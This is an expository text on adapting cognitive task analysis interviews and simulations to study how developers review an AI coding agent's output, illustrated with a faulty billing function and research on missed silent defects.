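The equipment probe is optional in ACTA, but in AI review it probably deserves more time than any other probe. It is based on the observation that experienced people know their equipment can mislead them, while novices usually believe it. The interviewer asks about times when the equipment disagreed with the interviewee's own judgement, or when only experience kept them from being misled. The probe matters more in AI review because a developer checking an agent's change may see only information produced by machines,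 whereas a fire commander can also rely on smoke, noise and the neighbours.

Hoffman's broader wording of this probe covers misleading data as well as misleading equipment. For a review, it helps to ask more narrowly about each thing the agent wrote: a time when the summary was wrong, when the tests passed but the code was faulty, and when a code comment described something the code didn't do. A developer who replies "I never trust the agent" has expressed an attitude but hasn't given the interviewer a cue. An example of a cue is that, according to the summary, the code would handle every status, but the code mentioned only one.

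However, the probe is biased toward stories in which the machine was wrong and the person noticed. In signal detection terms, the analyst collects hits but no misses or false alarms. A screen based on these stories would encourage reviewers to suspect every output.

Two more questions help to correct this. In Hoffman's version of the audit, the interviewer asks people who noticed something that others had missed whether they turned out to be right, and why. An analyst can extend this by asking for a time when the reviewer overruled the agent and the agent had been correct. For misses, McDermott and colleagues ask about a time when the interviewee missed something important because it didn't stand out clearly. The developer can answer either question only if they learned the outcome, so the analyst also learns about the feedback in this job when the developer has no answer.

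Because a new version of the agent may make different mistakes, the analyst should note beside each answer which agent the story is about and when it happened. Knowing the phrases one agent uses when it has skipped something may no longer help reviewers after the agent changes, though cues about how refunds work will still apply.

### MITRE's version for automated systems

McDermott and colleagues adapted the knowledge audit to the design of automated systems that work alongside people. They surveyed research on such systems and grouped its advice under ten themes. Those most relevant to a reviewer are *observability* (whether a person can see what the system is doing), *directing attention* (whether the system alerts the person to what matters), *directability* (whether the person can redirect the system) and *calibrated trust* (whether the person knows when to rely on it). They then wrote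 interview questions to bring out the details needed under each theme.

Their audit keeps seven of the eight ACTA headings and has no separate equipment probe. Questions about unreliable machines come under two of the other headings. With anomalies, the interviewer asks about conditions in which the system typically gives unreliable information. With self-monitoring, the interviewer asks what might indicate that something is amiss with the automated partner's performance, intent or assumptions. Among the other additions are questions about:

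- what the person wants the automation to report while it is working (big picture);
- a time when the person was confused about what the system was doing (big picture);
- situations in which an automated alert should keep watch on the person's behalf (past and future);
- what the person would need to understand in order to redirect the machine after a change of circumstances (improvising);
- what the person would *not* want a digital team member to do (job smarts).

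A full session takes 90 minutes, with the last hour spent on the audit. McDermott and colleagues consider three to five interviewees per role the bare minimum. They also advise interviewers to reassure people that automation will not replace them, though interviewers can honestly say this only if it's true.

After the interviews, the analysts sort the answers by theme and turn them into requirements. They can start from a general requirement and use the interviews to make it specific. For a telescope that runs itself, for example, analysts started from the requirement that an operator be able to redirect the automation. They then specified that the operator must be able to change how the telescope scans the sky and to intervene if the system starts to close the dome. Analysts can also start from what people said and write a "user story", a sentence that records who wants something, what they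 want and why. In a user story drawn from interviews about an army planning tool, a planner wants to know whether location data come from a military or a commercial source, to judge how likely an error is.

The story about location data would be a good model for a review screen because it identifies a piece of information and the judgement that depends on it. Another story from the same project is less convincing. Someone said that the system should indicate its confidence in its recommendations, and the analysts wrote this up as a wish for confidence levels with an explanation of how the system had calculated them. That is reasonable to want, but nothing in the remark suggests that the system would be less confident when its recommendation was wrong. If its confidence stayed high, the display would make faulty recommendations more persuasive.

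This is a general weakness of asking people about automation they haven't used yet. The original probes are about past events, while many of MITRE's additions are about what a person would like. Reviewers can say what confused them last week more reliably than they can say which feature would have prevented it. McDermott and colleagues themselves tell interviewers to keep pressing for specific examples. An analyst can use both sets of questions in one interview if they record wishes separately from cues that someone has used.

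Militello mentions that Fitzgerald and colleagues (2024) used the MITRE version to study how people and machines work together in space domain awareness, which involves tracking objects in orbit and working out what they are doing. This work somewhat resembles AI review, since an operator can't inspect a satellite directly and has to judge it through sensors and software. McDermott and colleagues illustrate one of their questions with a similar case, in which someone needs to know how satellites typically move to spot one that is behaving oddly. A reviewer of an agent's work likewise needs some record of the agent's normal output to recognize when something is unusual.

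### Three answers about the billing function

The analyst now takes the circled steps from the billing diagram, following each kind of charge through the code and judging the tests, and puts the probes to the same developer. The developer recalls an earlier billing function from the agent that had much the same fault. Three rows from the whiteboard might read:

| Example | Cues and strategies | Why newcomers struggle |
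|---|---|---|
| **Past and future.** The code added up every charge that wasn't cancelled. I knew that customers who had returned goods would complain when the bills went out. | The condition names one status and lets all the others through. No line creates a credit. I take one refunded charge and work out the bill by hand. | The condition is short and looks tidy. They check that it leaves out cancelled charges, which it does. |
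| **Anomalies.** The tests had no refunded charge. | The billing rules have three statuses and the tests use two. I write down the cases I expect before I open the tests. | They read the tests that exist and see that all of them pass. A missing test leaves nothing on the screen to notice. |
| **Equipment.** The summary said the function handled all charge statuses. | The summary says "all", but the code mentions only one status. I read the code before the summary. | The summary, code and tests agree, so they count this as three confirmations. The same agent wrote all three. |

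The analyst needed two follow-up questions to get the second row. The developer first said that the tests "looked a bit thin". The analyst asked what thin looked like, and the developer said there weren't enough cases. The analyst then asked which case was missing, and the developer counted off the three statuses and stopped at refunds. Only this last answer is specific enough for a designer to show on a screen.

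The hand calculation in the first row is quick. Suppose a customer has an approved charge of $100, a refunded charge of $40 and a cancelled charge of $25. The bill should list the $100 charge, the $40 charge and a $40 credit, for a total of $100. The agent's function would return $140. One refunded charge is enough for the developer to see the fault, but the developer has to think of trying one.

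The analyst records the first two rows as practised judgement about the shop's billing. The third row depends partly on how this agent writes summaries, and the developer has seen only a handful of them, so the analyst marks it as a hypothesis.

The analyst also asks how often the developer has seen a condition like "everything except cancelled" in sound code. The developer has seen it quite often, for example in a report that counts open orders. The condition is a warning sign only where the rules treat the remaining statuses differently, as they do on a bill. A screen that highlighted every such condition would mostly interrupt the developer unnecessarily.

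## Taking a reviewer through a difficult case: the simulation interview

In the simulation interview, every developer works through the same difficult case, so the analyst can compare their answers. This is harder in the knowledge audit, where developers choose their own examples and two of them may describe changes too different to compare. Militello explains that the ACTA team adapted the simulation interview from the critical decision method, in which interviewers often struggled to build the timeline and sometimes got a jumbled account. A prepared scenario supplies the incident and the order of events.

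### The procedure

1. The interviewer chooses a hard scenario and hands it over with pencil and paper, explaining that the questions will be about the decisions and judgements the interviewee would make.
2. The interviewee works through the scenario from start to finish.
3. The interviewee lists the main events and decision points, and the interviewer writes them down the left side of a whiteboard.
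4. At each decision point, the interviewer asks four questions before moving on to the next. What would you do here? What do you think is going on? What information led you to think so? What would an inexperienced person get wrong, and which cues would they miss?

In a sample interview from Militello and colleagues, a fire commander first describes arriving at a burning building on a cold night. The commander's actions include accounting for the residents by name and asking the neighbours about them, but not taking the neighbours' word for it. The commander judges that people already outside need shelter and that the building may collapse. The cues are poor materials, such as metal that buckles in a fire, and an attic that runs the length of the building. A novice might lose count of the residents and send firefighters to look for people who aren't there.

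The 1995 version of the interview had five questions, starting with the one about assessment. The designers read notes from graduate students who had tried it and found that the students had trouble following the interviewee's story. People usually assess a situation before they act, but when they tell a story they tend to say what they did and then explain why. The designers therefore moved the question about actions to the front.

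They also dropped a question about whether the interviewee could interpret the situation differently or would consider another course of action. The students couldn't easily distinguish its answers from answers about novices' errors, so the same material appeared in two columns.

This was sensible for beginners, but some of the lost information matters in AI review, where a sound output may look faulty. An analyst can recover it by asking, "What would have persuaded you to accept the change at this point?" Reviewers are unlikely to answer that question by describing a mistake a novice would make.

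### Why difficulty matters more than realism

The interview's designers worried that people developing courses would have no simulator to use. They tried written case studies, exercises with maps and other props, and complex military simulators, and were surprised to find that realism mattered little as long as the scenario was challenging. For a car mechanic, one written page was enough. This is probably because people can handle an easy case by following their routine, which leaves the interviewer little to ask about, however realistic the equipment is.

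This conclusion comes from the designers' experience rather than a controlled comparison, and it probably holds only if the scenario contains the cues that matter. The hospital team that Militello worked with on sepsis packed a mannequin's hands and feet in ice before each session because cold limbs are a sign of poor circulation. They also showed physicians videos and pictures of the skin and left them to interpret the images. If a written note had said that the patient had poor circulation, the physicians would not have had to notice it themselves.

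A scenario for the billing review therefore shouldn't mention that the tests omit refunds. It should also let developers look for cues as they normally do. They couldn't run the function or search the shop's code for other places that create credits if the scenario were on paper. Since developers review code on a screen anyway, the analyst can easily give them the real review tool.

### Building scenarios from AI outputs

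Militello and colleagues recommend using an existing scenario where possible, because writing a new one may require its own task analysis. For a team that already uses an AI system, stored outputs are a good substitute. The analyst can pick an output that was later found to be faulty and reconstruct what the reviewer had at the time. For a pull request, that means the request, the summary, the diff, the test results and access to the same documents. The analyst must remove anything added later, such as colleagues' comments or the correction.

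The fault should be one that the system actually makes. If the analyst breaks one line of a sound change by hand, the agent's summary and tests will still describe the original code, and the developer could find the fault by spotting the mismatch. That cue may be missing when the agent misunderstands the task and writes the code, summary and tests to fit its misunderstanding. A better way to get more cases is to give the agent the same request several times and keep the outputs that turn out to be wrong. After an update to the agent, the analyst should check that the new version still makes such mistakes.

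Some of the outputs should be correct, and the most useful of these look suspicious. In one of the sepsis project's six scenarios, a child had an abnormally fast heart rhythm, which a physician could easily mistake for sepsis. For the billing review, the analyst could use the report that counts open orders, where the "everything except cancelled" condition is correct.

The sepsis team also made the cases harder by controlling when information arrived. They set scenarios early in the illness, when the signs are subtle, because training usually covered the acute phase. In a "garden path" scenario, the child at first seemed to have simple fluid loss, and signs of sepsis appeared only later. An analyst can similarly replay an agent's log for a person who monitors agents, starting well before the first error message and pausing wherever the person might step in.

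Logs can be hard to follow, so the analyst may need to redraw them. *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety*, a study of anaesthesia during operations, based its scenarios on the research group's earlier observations. The researchers drew each scenario as a chart of tasks against time and asked experts to reflect on it instead of recalling a critical incident.

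Developers in an interview will expect to find something wrong, however carefully the analyst builds the scenarios. The analyst can learn from their answers what they look for when they are alert, but not how often they would catch the fault during ordinary work. Measuring that takes a statistical test with planted errors.

### Speaking aloud, answering afterwards and remembering

An analyst can ask for a developer's thoughts during the review, straight afterwards, or long after a real incident.

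Speaking aloud during the review relies least on memory. *Cognitive processes of scientific problem-solving while using simulations*, a comparison of experts and novices, used this method because people who report afterwards may add, remove or alter steps. But *Why the gaze behavior of expert physicians and novice medical students differ* points out that talking can interfere with the task, and that people report only part of their thinking because they think faster than they speak. Talking might also improve a review, since a developer who has to say "the tests pass" out loud may start to wonder what the tests cover.

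*Development and preliminary user testing of the DCIDA*, which tested a decision aid for patients, tried to limit the interference by telling people to talk as if to themselves, without explaining anything, and by prompting them only after ten seconds of silence. A developer reading dense code may need longer than that.

An analyst can avoid disturbing the review by asking questions immediately after it ends. In *Cognitive interviews* (Weinger, Anders and colleagues, 2023), experienced anaesthesiologists managed four simulated crises in a day and were interviewed for 40 minutes after each one. At that rate, an analyst can cover only a few cases with each developer, perhaps one faulty output and a similar one that is sound.

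The main danger is hindsight. *Clinical decision-making and adaptive expertise in residency* reports interviews with clinicians both during and after their work. The later interviews gave more thorough accounts of the clinicians' reasoning, but some clinicians began to say things like "I should have done this". Such a remark describes a better decision than the one the clinician made, and a designer needs to know about the actual decision. The analyst should therefore wait until the questions are over to reveal whether the output was faulty. Weinger and colleagues gave no feedback on performance until the end of the day.

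A recording can help people remember. *A Review on Research and Evaluation Methods for Investigating Self-Transcendence* describes a method in which people watch a replay filmed from their own viewpoint and report what they were thinking. For a developer, a screen recording is enough. It shows which files the developer opened and in what order, so the developer only has to remember why. Having a file on the screen doesn't prove that the developer noticed anything in it, so the analyst still has to ask what they noticed.

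An account of a past incident depends most on memory, and the person usually knows how it ended, but the analyst hears about a decision that had real consequences. All these methods are limited by their reliance on people's reports of their own thinking. For the billing review, it seems best to record the screen while developers work silently, then question them over the replay as soon as they reach a verdict. If the order in which they noticed things is still unclear, the analyst can ask them to think aloud on another case.

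### When the critical decision method is worth two hours

Militello and colleagues suspect that ACTA produces more superficial information than the critical decision method. The critical decision method's two-hour interview is most likely to be worth the time when a stored output can't reproduce what made the decision difficult. For example, a developer may have stopped a double refund because of something a colleague mentioned at lunch, or may have had to hold up a release that a manager wanted that day. Neither fact would be in the pull request, so the analyst wouldn't know to put it in a scenario.

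The method can also supply scenarios when a team has no records to draw on. The sepsis team collected 23 real incidents from 14 interviews and based their scenarios on them. But if developers seldom hear which of their approved changes failed, they will have few incidents to recall, even in a two-hour interview.

Hoffman offers a shorter version, the recent case walkthrough, in which the interviewer asks about the person's latest problem, builds a timeline and goes through it step by step. It mainly serves to introduce the analyst to the field and establish rapport. It is a poor substitute for a hard scenario because the latest problem may well have been easy. But some of its questions suit AI review very well because they concern guidance that a person consults while making a judgement. One is "How did you know if you could trust the guidance?", and another asks whether the person had to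 modify it. An analyst could ask both about an agent's summary.

Researchers often study ordinary cases. Swaby, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, reviewed 80 studies of clinicians' decisions in real settings. The critical decision method was the most common approach, used in 37 studies. Of the 80, 64 dealt with routine or typical events, 13 with challenging ones and only 3 with rare events or anomalies. Routine cases make sense for teaching a standard operation but are less useful for designing a review screen, because a reviewer who handles them well may still miss an unusual fault.

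### A study of intelligence analysts

Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong, in *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* (2021), used the critical decision method to guide the design of AI systems for defence intelligence. They interviewed seven analysts by video and left out one whose role was very different from the others'. Each interview lasted about 30 to 45 minutes and covered one memorable piece of work from start to finish. One researcher sorted the transcripts into themes and drew a diagram of each analyst's reasoning, which the analyst then checked.

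The six analysts described similar thinking, although they worked on different subjects. The researchers grouped it into six overlapping themes:

- noticing that something calls for analysis;
- recognising what the customer needs;
- using intuition to fill gaps in an early picture;
- following lines of inquiry;
- testing the resulting insights, often by having a colleague argue against them;
- making a claim, with its caveats and a trail back to the sources.

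For each theme, Hepenstal and colleagues asked what expertise the work required and how a person could acquire it. One analyst, for example, looked through reports for anything unusual. This requires knowing what is usual, which people learn by reading many reports. The researchers therefore want a system that flags unusual patterns to show why a pattern is unusual and what a typical one looks like. They want a system that retrieves similar past reports to show which features matched, so that the analyst can judge whether the resemblance matters.

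The second question is a valuable addition to the usual ACTA questions. A screen that flags unusual reports and hides ordinary ones might help today's analysts but deprive new analysts of the reading that earlier analysts learned from. A tool that hides routine code changes from developers could have the same effect.

The evidence behind the recommendations is fairly thin. The researchers treated the analysts as experts because of their years of varied experience, without testing their judgement, and interviewed no novices for comparison. They applied their findings to example AI systems and left the design of new systems to future work. Much of the advice amounts to making systems transparent, which a designer might have recommended without any interviews. The analysts also described how they produce intelligence assessments, so a designer would need further interviews to learn how they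 check one written by an AI system.

### One decision point, several reviewers

Militello and colleagues suggest giving several experts the same scenario to find out where more than one action or interpretation is reasonable, and giving it to novices for contrast. Each person should be interviewed separately. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which people spent 20 minutes overseeing an AI system's grading, then identified their strategies in groups and made a paper mock-up of a better interface. Doing the task first gives the group something concrete to discuss, but a confident participant may persuade the others before anyone has recorded their views.

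The analyst at the online shop now uses the faulty billing function as a scenario. The developer who described a similar fault in the knowledge audit would look for refunds immediately, so the analyst chooses three other good reviewers and a newcomer. All four list the same decision point: the tests have passed, and they must decide whether to merge the function or look further. The first reviewer's answers are:

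| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| **Action** | Look further. I'd check which statuses the tests use, then run the function on one refunded charge. |
| **Assessment** | Approved and cancelled charges probably work. Nobody has tried a refund. |
| **Critical cues** | The billing rules have three statuses and the tests use two. No line in the function creates a credit. |
| **Likely novice errors** | Taking the green mark to mean that the whole request works. Counting the tests without asking which cases they cover. |

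The second reviewer notices the same cues but would send the change back at once and ask the agent for a refund test. Running the function takes a few minutes, while sending the change back requires another round with the agent. Both actions are reasonable, so the designer should build a screen that allows both.

The third reviewer also sees that the tests omit refunds but would merge the function, believing that a separate program adds the credits at the end of the month. Because the reviewers disagree about a fact, the analyst asks the person in charge of billing, who confirms that no such program exists and that the function must create the credit itself. If the third reviewer had been right, the other two might have objected to a sound change. The analyst learns that reviewers need to know where credits come from, which nobody can tell from the pull request.

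The newcomer merges the function. The analyst compares the cues that each person mentioned before hearing the answer:

| Cue | Good reviewers | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| All tests passed | All three | Yes |
| The summary says that all statuses work | Two of three | Yes |
| No test has a refunded charge | All three | No |
| No line creates a credit | All three | No |

The last two cues are candidates for the screen, though the analyst should try the scenario on another newcomer or two before relying on the difference. To find out why the newcomer didn't mention them, the analyst waits until the main questions are over, then puts the list of statuses beside the tests and asks what the newcomer makes of it. If the newcomer immediately asks where the refund test is, they understood the rule but hadn't noticed the gap, and a better layout might be enough. If the newcomer sees nothing wrong, they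 also need an explanation of how refunds work.

The report that counts open orders provides a further check. Its tests don't include every status either, but all three good reviewers accept it, because they use a missing test as a cue only where the statuses need different treatment. The newcomer accepts it too, again because the tests passed.

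## How complete and accurate experts' accounts are

The analyst at the online shop now has several pages of cues, nearly all taken from what developers said about their own thinking. People who are good at a job can still describe it badly. They leave out steps they no longer notice, give mistaken reasons for their judgements, name cues that don't work, and can't report faults they never knew they missed. The designer will build these errors into the screen unless the analyst finds them first.

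### The trial of ACTA

Militello and colleagues tested ACTA with 23 graduate students, mostly of psychology, who knew nothing about the jobs they would study. Twelve interviewed fire commanders about sizing up a fire, and 11 interviewed Navy electronic warfare technicians about analysing signals for threats. All 23 attended a two-hour introduction to cognitive task analysis. Eleven of the 23 then took a six-hour ACTA workshop, while the other 12 devised their own questions. Each student led one interview, observed another, and spent four hours turning the notes into a cognitive demands table, at least ten learning objectives for a course, and changes to a training manual.

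Experienced people from each job and two of the researchers rated the results without knowing which students had learned ACTA. The ratings for the ACTA students were:

| What the raters judged | Firefighting | Electronic warfare |
|---|---|---|
| Table items that concerned thinking | 92% | 94% |
| Information in the tables that only experienced people would be likely to know | 95% | 90% |
| Learning objectives that were accurate | 92% | 54% |
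| Changes to the manual that were accurate | 89% | 65% |

Overall, 93% of the table items concerned thinking. An item counted, even if it was incorrect, as long as it described a mental skill or challenge, such as deciding whether there will be enough water. The accuracy ratings are more useful to a designer, and they differ sharply between the two jobs. Militello and colleagues suspect that the students struggled with the technical language of electronic warfare. In a number of cases, the raters knew what a student must have meant, but the wording was wrong.

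The raters also disagreed with each other. The two electronic warfare instructors, who had served on different types of ship, gave the same accuracy rating to only 68% of the learning objectives, compared with 88% for the two firefighting instructors. The researchers used the ratings of the instructor with more experience at sea, so the 54% depends heavily on one person's opinion.

An analyst who doesn't write software could easily garble a developer's account of a billing function in the same way. Showing the developer each written cue and asking for corrections would catch many of these errors, but the trial didn't include this step.

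The researchers were surprised to find few differences between students who had learned ACTA and those who used ordinary interviewing, although the ACTA students felt more confident about leading an interview (4.18 out of 5, against 3.25). They cite the small samples and the wide variation in how comfortable students were with interviewing as possible reasons. They also note that all the students had learned to fill in a cognitive demands table during the introduction, so some of those without ACTA training may have used its headings as an interview guide. Militello's 2026 summary of the trial includes the ACTA students' success but not the result of the comparison. Analysts therefore have good reason to ask about cues and novices' errors, but much weaker reason to think that ACTA's exact questions are better than others on the same subjects.

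The students also rarely produced the same items. Every ACTA student in firefighting collected something about assessing the situation and something about planning, but one might write "look of the smoke" where another wrote "color and movement of smoke". Only the second phrase is specific enough for a designer to know what to show on a screen. The researchers tried to count the matches but gave up because they had to guess too often whether two phrases meant the same thing. They attribute the differences to the students' ignorance of the job and to each student having heard only two experts instead of the recommended three to five.

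The raters judged training materials, and nobody built or tested a screen. Expert ratings are also a limited test of accuracy, because an experienced instructor can spot a student's misunderstanding but will probably approve a mistaken belief that the whole profession shares. Rating the items in a table doesn't measure how much is missing from it.

### Steps that experts no longer notice

Surgeons teach by describing what they do, so researchers can measure how much they leave out. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three colorectal surgeons as each taught a colonoscopy to a trainee. All three had a reputation as outstanding teachers, and the researchers had told them to think aloud and to be as thorough as possible. An investigator then went through the films with the surgeons, asked about the thinking behind each part, and used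 the answers to compile checklists of essential steps and decision points. These are the shares of the checklists that each surgeon had covered while teaching:

| Surgeon | Said what to do | Said how to do it | Described the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The checklist includes decisions that a trainee badly needs to know about, such as how hard to push without causing harm and whether the patient is tolerating the procedure. Sullivan and colleagues explain that with long practice, the steps of a skill run together and no longer need conscious attention, so the surgeon has trouble reporting them.

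The percentages are rough because a single analyst compiled the checklists from interviews with the same three surgeons, and the researchers could find no independent standard to check them against. If the interviews also missed some steps, the surgeons left out even more than the table shows.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a similar study of cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the neck. Three surgeons taught the procedure, and three others helped to establish the full list of 46 steps. While teaching, the first three left out an average of 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. In interviews, they described an average of 20 steps unprompted and 31 with the help of an interviewer's questions, which still left out about a third.

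Interviewing more experts helps, but they may all leave out the same steps, because practice tends to make the same steps automatic for everyone. Three experts who each leave out a third of the steps would together miss only about 4% (⅓ × ⅓ × ⅓) if their omissions were random, and they probably miss more in practice.

Swaby and colleagues state that experts may leave out up to 70% of the steps needed to perform a task, citing a study of surgeons teaching cricothyrotomy. Only six of the 80 studies in their review investigated omission. The figure shows that omission can be severe, but it doesn't predict how much a developer will leave out when describing a code review. Developers may omit less because reading code is slower and more deliberate than guiding an instrument. But the surgeons described their decisions less well than their actions, and a code review consists largely of decisions,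 so developers could also omit more.

There is some evidence that interviews suit this kind of work. In *Development of a methodology for optimizing the elicited knowledge*, Chao compared four ways of eliciting knowledge in an experiment with 24 people. Interviews produced better knowledge than thinking aloud for debugging, but the methods did not differ significantly for diagnosis and interpretation.

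Experts may also leave things out for social reasons. Gore, Banks and McDowall (2018), in *Developing cognitive task analysis and the importance of socio-cognitive competence/insight*, describe training 25 engineers in the petroleum additives business to interview expert colleagues with ACTA. Some of the engineers produced much less detailed diagrams and audits than others. In one case, the interviewee felt sure of having given "robust" information, but the answers had reportedly been monosyllabic and at times condescending, which the people involved attributed to a difference in seniority. A senior developer at the shop might treat a junior analyst the same way. The engineers found it helpful when the interviewer varied the questions and summarised the answers at key points.

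Omissions often appear in the analyst's notes as missing steps. The developer opens a function and then knows that it's wrong, or says "you can just see it". A screen recording makes these gaps easier to find. Before reading a billing function, one of the shop's best reviewers might always search the code for other places that create credits, but never mention it. The analyst can replay the search and ask what the reviewer was looking for. The analyst can also give the written steps to a newcomer and watch where they get stuck.

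People who are partway to expertise can also help, because they still have to think about steps that experts perform automatically. A summary from the University of British Columbia describes a pilot project in dentistry that compared clinical teachers with trained students at the most demanding points of a procedure. The researchers identified possible blind spots in the experts' teaching and suggested that the students could help novices learn. At the shop, a developer with a year's experience of the billing code might remember learning things that the senior reviewers now take for granted.

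### Reasons that people work out afterwards

A reviewer may remember every step of a review and still be wrong about what led to the verdict. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments in which people couldn't report what had influenced them. In one, people who feared snakes looked at slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The experimenters had faked the sound so that it sped up before electric shocks but stayed steady when a snake appeared. These people later went closer to a live snake than others who believed the sounds had nothing to do with them, but their answers about how frightened they were of snakes showed no change.

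Nisbett and Wilson argue that when people explain a judgement, they work out what would plausibly have caused it rather than remembering how they reached it. The reasons they give will be right if the real influence was easy to notice and a plausible cause, and wrong otherwise.

A developer who rejects a billing function might sincerely cite a missing refund test, which is a very plausible reason, even if the length of the change first made them suspicious. A designer who relied on that explanation would then overlook the influence of length, which affects every review.

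People can also misremember their earlier opinions. In another experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, people wrote essays against their own views, came to agree with what they had written, and then reported that they had held the new opinion a week earlier, before writing the essay. Similarly, a developer who at first thought the function was fine may say, after finding the fault, that it had looked wrong from the start. The analyst can guard against this by asking for a provisional verdict partway through the review.

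In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) defend using people's accounts of their own thinking as data. They argue that inaccurate reports arise when researchers ask about something the person never attended to, because the person then has to infer an answer. People can report what they were attending to, especially if they do so at the time. In one of Ericsson and Simon's examples, someone who has solved a problem says that they used subgoals. That claim alone is weak evidence because it could be a guess. If the person immediately describes a particular subgoal that fits the other evidence, they have probably remembered it.

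The two pairs of authors disagree about whether people have any direct access to their own reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson hold that even correct explanations come from a theory that happens to be right. An analyst doesn't need to settle this, because both papers give grounds to distrust a general explanation of why someone made a judgment. This is another reason to ask what the developer noticed in a particular change. To answer ACTA's question about what information led to an assessment, a person has to draw on both memory and theory, and the analyst should trust the memory more.

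Militello cites research in which people described incidents the same way three and five months after the first interview. But people can repeat a mistaken explanation just as consistently, so asking the same question again won't expose it.

The order of events is more revealing. If a developer says a missing test made them reject a change in the fourth minute, but the recording shows that they first opened the tests in the sixth, the missing test can't have prompted the rejection. The analyst can also ask a colleague who hasn't seen the review to guess the reasons for the verdict. Ericsson and Simon cite Nisbett and Wilson's finding that people were no better than observers at identifying what had influenced them. If the colleague's guess matches the reviewer's explanation, the explanation may still be true, but it adds little to what common sense would suggest.

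A small experiment gives stronger evidence. If developers say they ignore the agent's summary, the analyst can show the same faulty change to some of them with the summary and to others without it. If those who see the summary approve the change much more often, the summary is influencing them.

### Cues that people believe in but that do not work

People can accurately describe the cues they rely on every day even when those cues are almost useless. For example, police officers, like most people, commonly say that liars avoid eye contact and fidget, but experiments have found that these signs barely distinguish liars from people who are telling the truth. Officers seldom learn for certain who lied to them, so they don't get the feedback they need to develop real expertise.

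Like stock traders, officers could describe such cues fluently in an interview, and a designer could then build a screen that draws attention to averted eyes. The mistake would be harder to spot if the officers agreed with each other, because they could all have picked up the same belief from colleagues or popular culture.

The best warning sign that an expert's account may be inaccurate is a cue without a confirmed outcome. Suppose several developers at the shop say they distrust agent-written code with very long comments. The analyst should ask each of them for a time when long comments accompanied a fault that was later confirmed. If they can only remember feeling suspicious, there is no evidence for the cue yet. It may still be a good cue, and the analyst can check by counting how often it appears in faulty and in sound changes.

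### Faults that reviewers never knew they had missed

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without careful checking. Some had done so deliberately because the stakes were low or they were in a hurry. Others realised only later that they hadn't been paying attention. One person said that discovering an AI system had cited an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it". Interviews like these can cover only the lapses that people eventually noticed, so the researchers then ran an experiment in which they knew where the faults were.

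Thirty-six people with at least basic skill in the programming language Python each completed six short tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's first attempt at each task was one of three kinds:

- correct code, which passed an automatic check;
- code with a *visible defect*, which failed the check and came with a comment exposing the problem;
- code with a *silent defect*, which passed the check but broke a less obvious requirement.

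Everyone received two tasks of each kind. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the check covered only basic functions. They moved on once they were satisfied with the code and it had passed the check.

One task used the same three charge statuses as the shop's billing function. In the version with a silent defect, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants might not have found this by rerunning the task's example or asking the agent to check its work. A test with one charge and an equal refund would have revealed it, because the total should have been zero.

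Participants resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. If an analyst had interviewed them then, they would presumably have said the review had gone well.

Confidence was also a poor guide to which tasks were hard. Only 1 of 12 people resolved the silent defect in a task about overlapping class times, compared with 9 of 12 for the billing task. Average confidence was above 4 for both tasks.

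Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened to each silent defect:

| What the participant did | Number of defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Investigated a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
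| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In most of the failures, the participant was active but never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. A screen that helped people think of the right test might have prevented some of these. The five participants who misread the evidence needed help interpreting it.

Self-rated beginners in Python resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The groups were small (6, 23 and 7 people), and the association between programming skill and success was moderate (a rank correlation of 0.34). Experience with AI agents had no detectable association with success. An analyst choosing whom to interview should therefore give more weight to programming skill than to how often someone uses an agent.

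Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence, but only for comparing tasks done by the same person. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost one point higher on a five-point scale for the defect they resolved. But people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not spend more time or run more tests than others. An analyst will probably learn more by asking a developer which of two reviews they did more carefully than by asking whether they are a careful reviewer.

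Time was another sign of whether participants resolved the silent defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they did and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. When they resolved it, they also spent a larger share of the time without typing (62% against 43%). They may have been reading or thinking during the pauses, though the recordings can't confirm this. When replaying a developer's review, the analyst should stop at the long pauses and ask what the developer was considering.

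After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They resolved 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They were no more likely to make extra checks afterwards, but their checks more often led them to recognise the defect. Practice may account for some of the improvement. Their average confidence hardly changed, falling from 4.17 to 4.09.

A visible defect may also have made people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the researchers treat the pattern as only suggestive.

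The shop can't use 39% as an estimate of its own developers' success rate. The experiment used short tasks and planted defects, and most of the participants were not advanced programmers. One participant said the tasks seemed too unimportant to deserve much effort. Developers who know the shop's code might do better, although real pull requests are often longer and harder to follow.

If every story in an analyst's notes ends with the reviewer catching the error, that is a sign that reviewers have missed errors they don't know about. The analyst can then look for missed errors in the records and show them to the reviewers. Suppose the shop finds two approved code changes that later led to wrong bills. In both, the customer had returned the goods in a later month than the purchase, and the code had put the credit on the wrong bill. None of the developers had mentioned dates in an interview.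 When the analyst shows them the two changes, they agree that the tests should include a refund from a later month, which is a cue the good reviewers weren't using.

### Comparing the cues people name with the cues that work

To check the cues more systematically, the analyst can compare the ones reviewers name, the ones that predict reviewers' decisions, and the ones that predict whether an output is faulty. Psychologists call this kind of comparison a lens model analysis.

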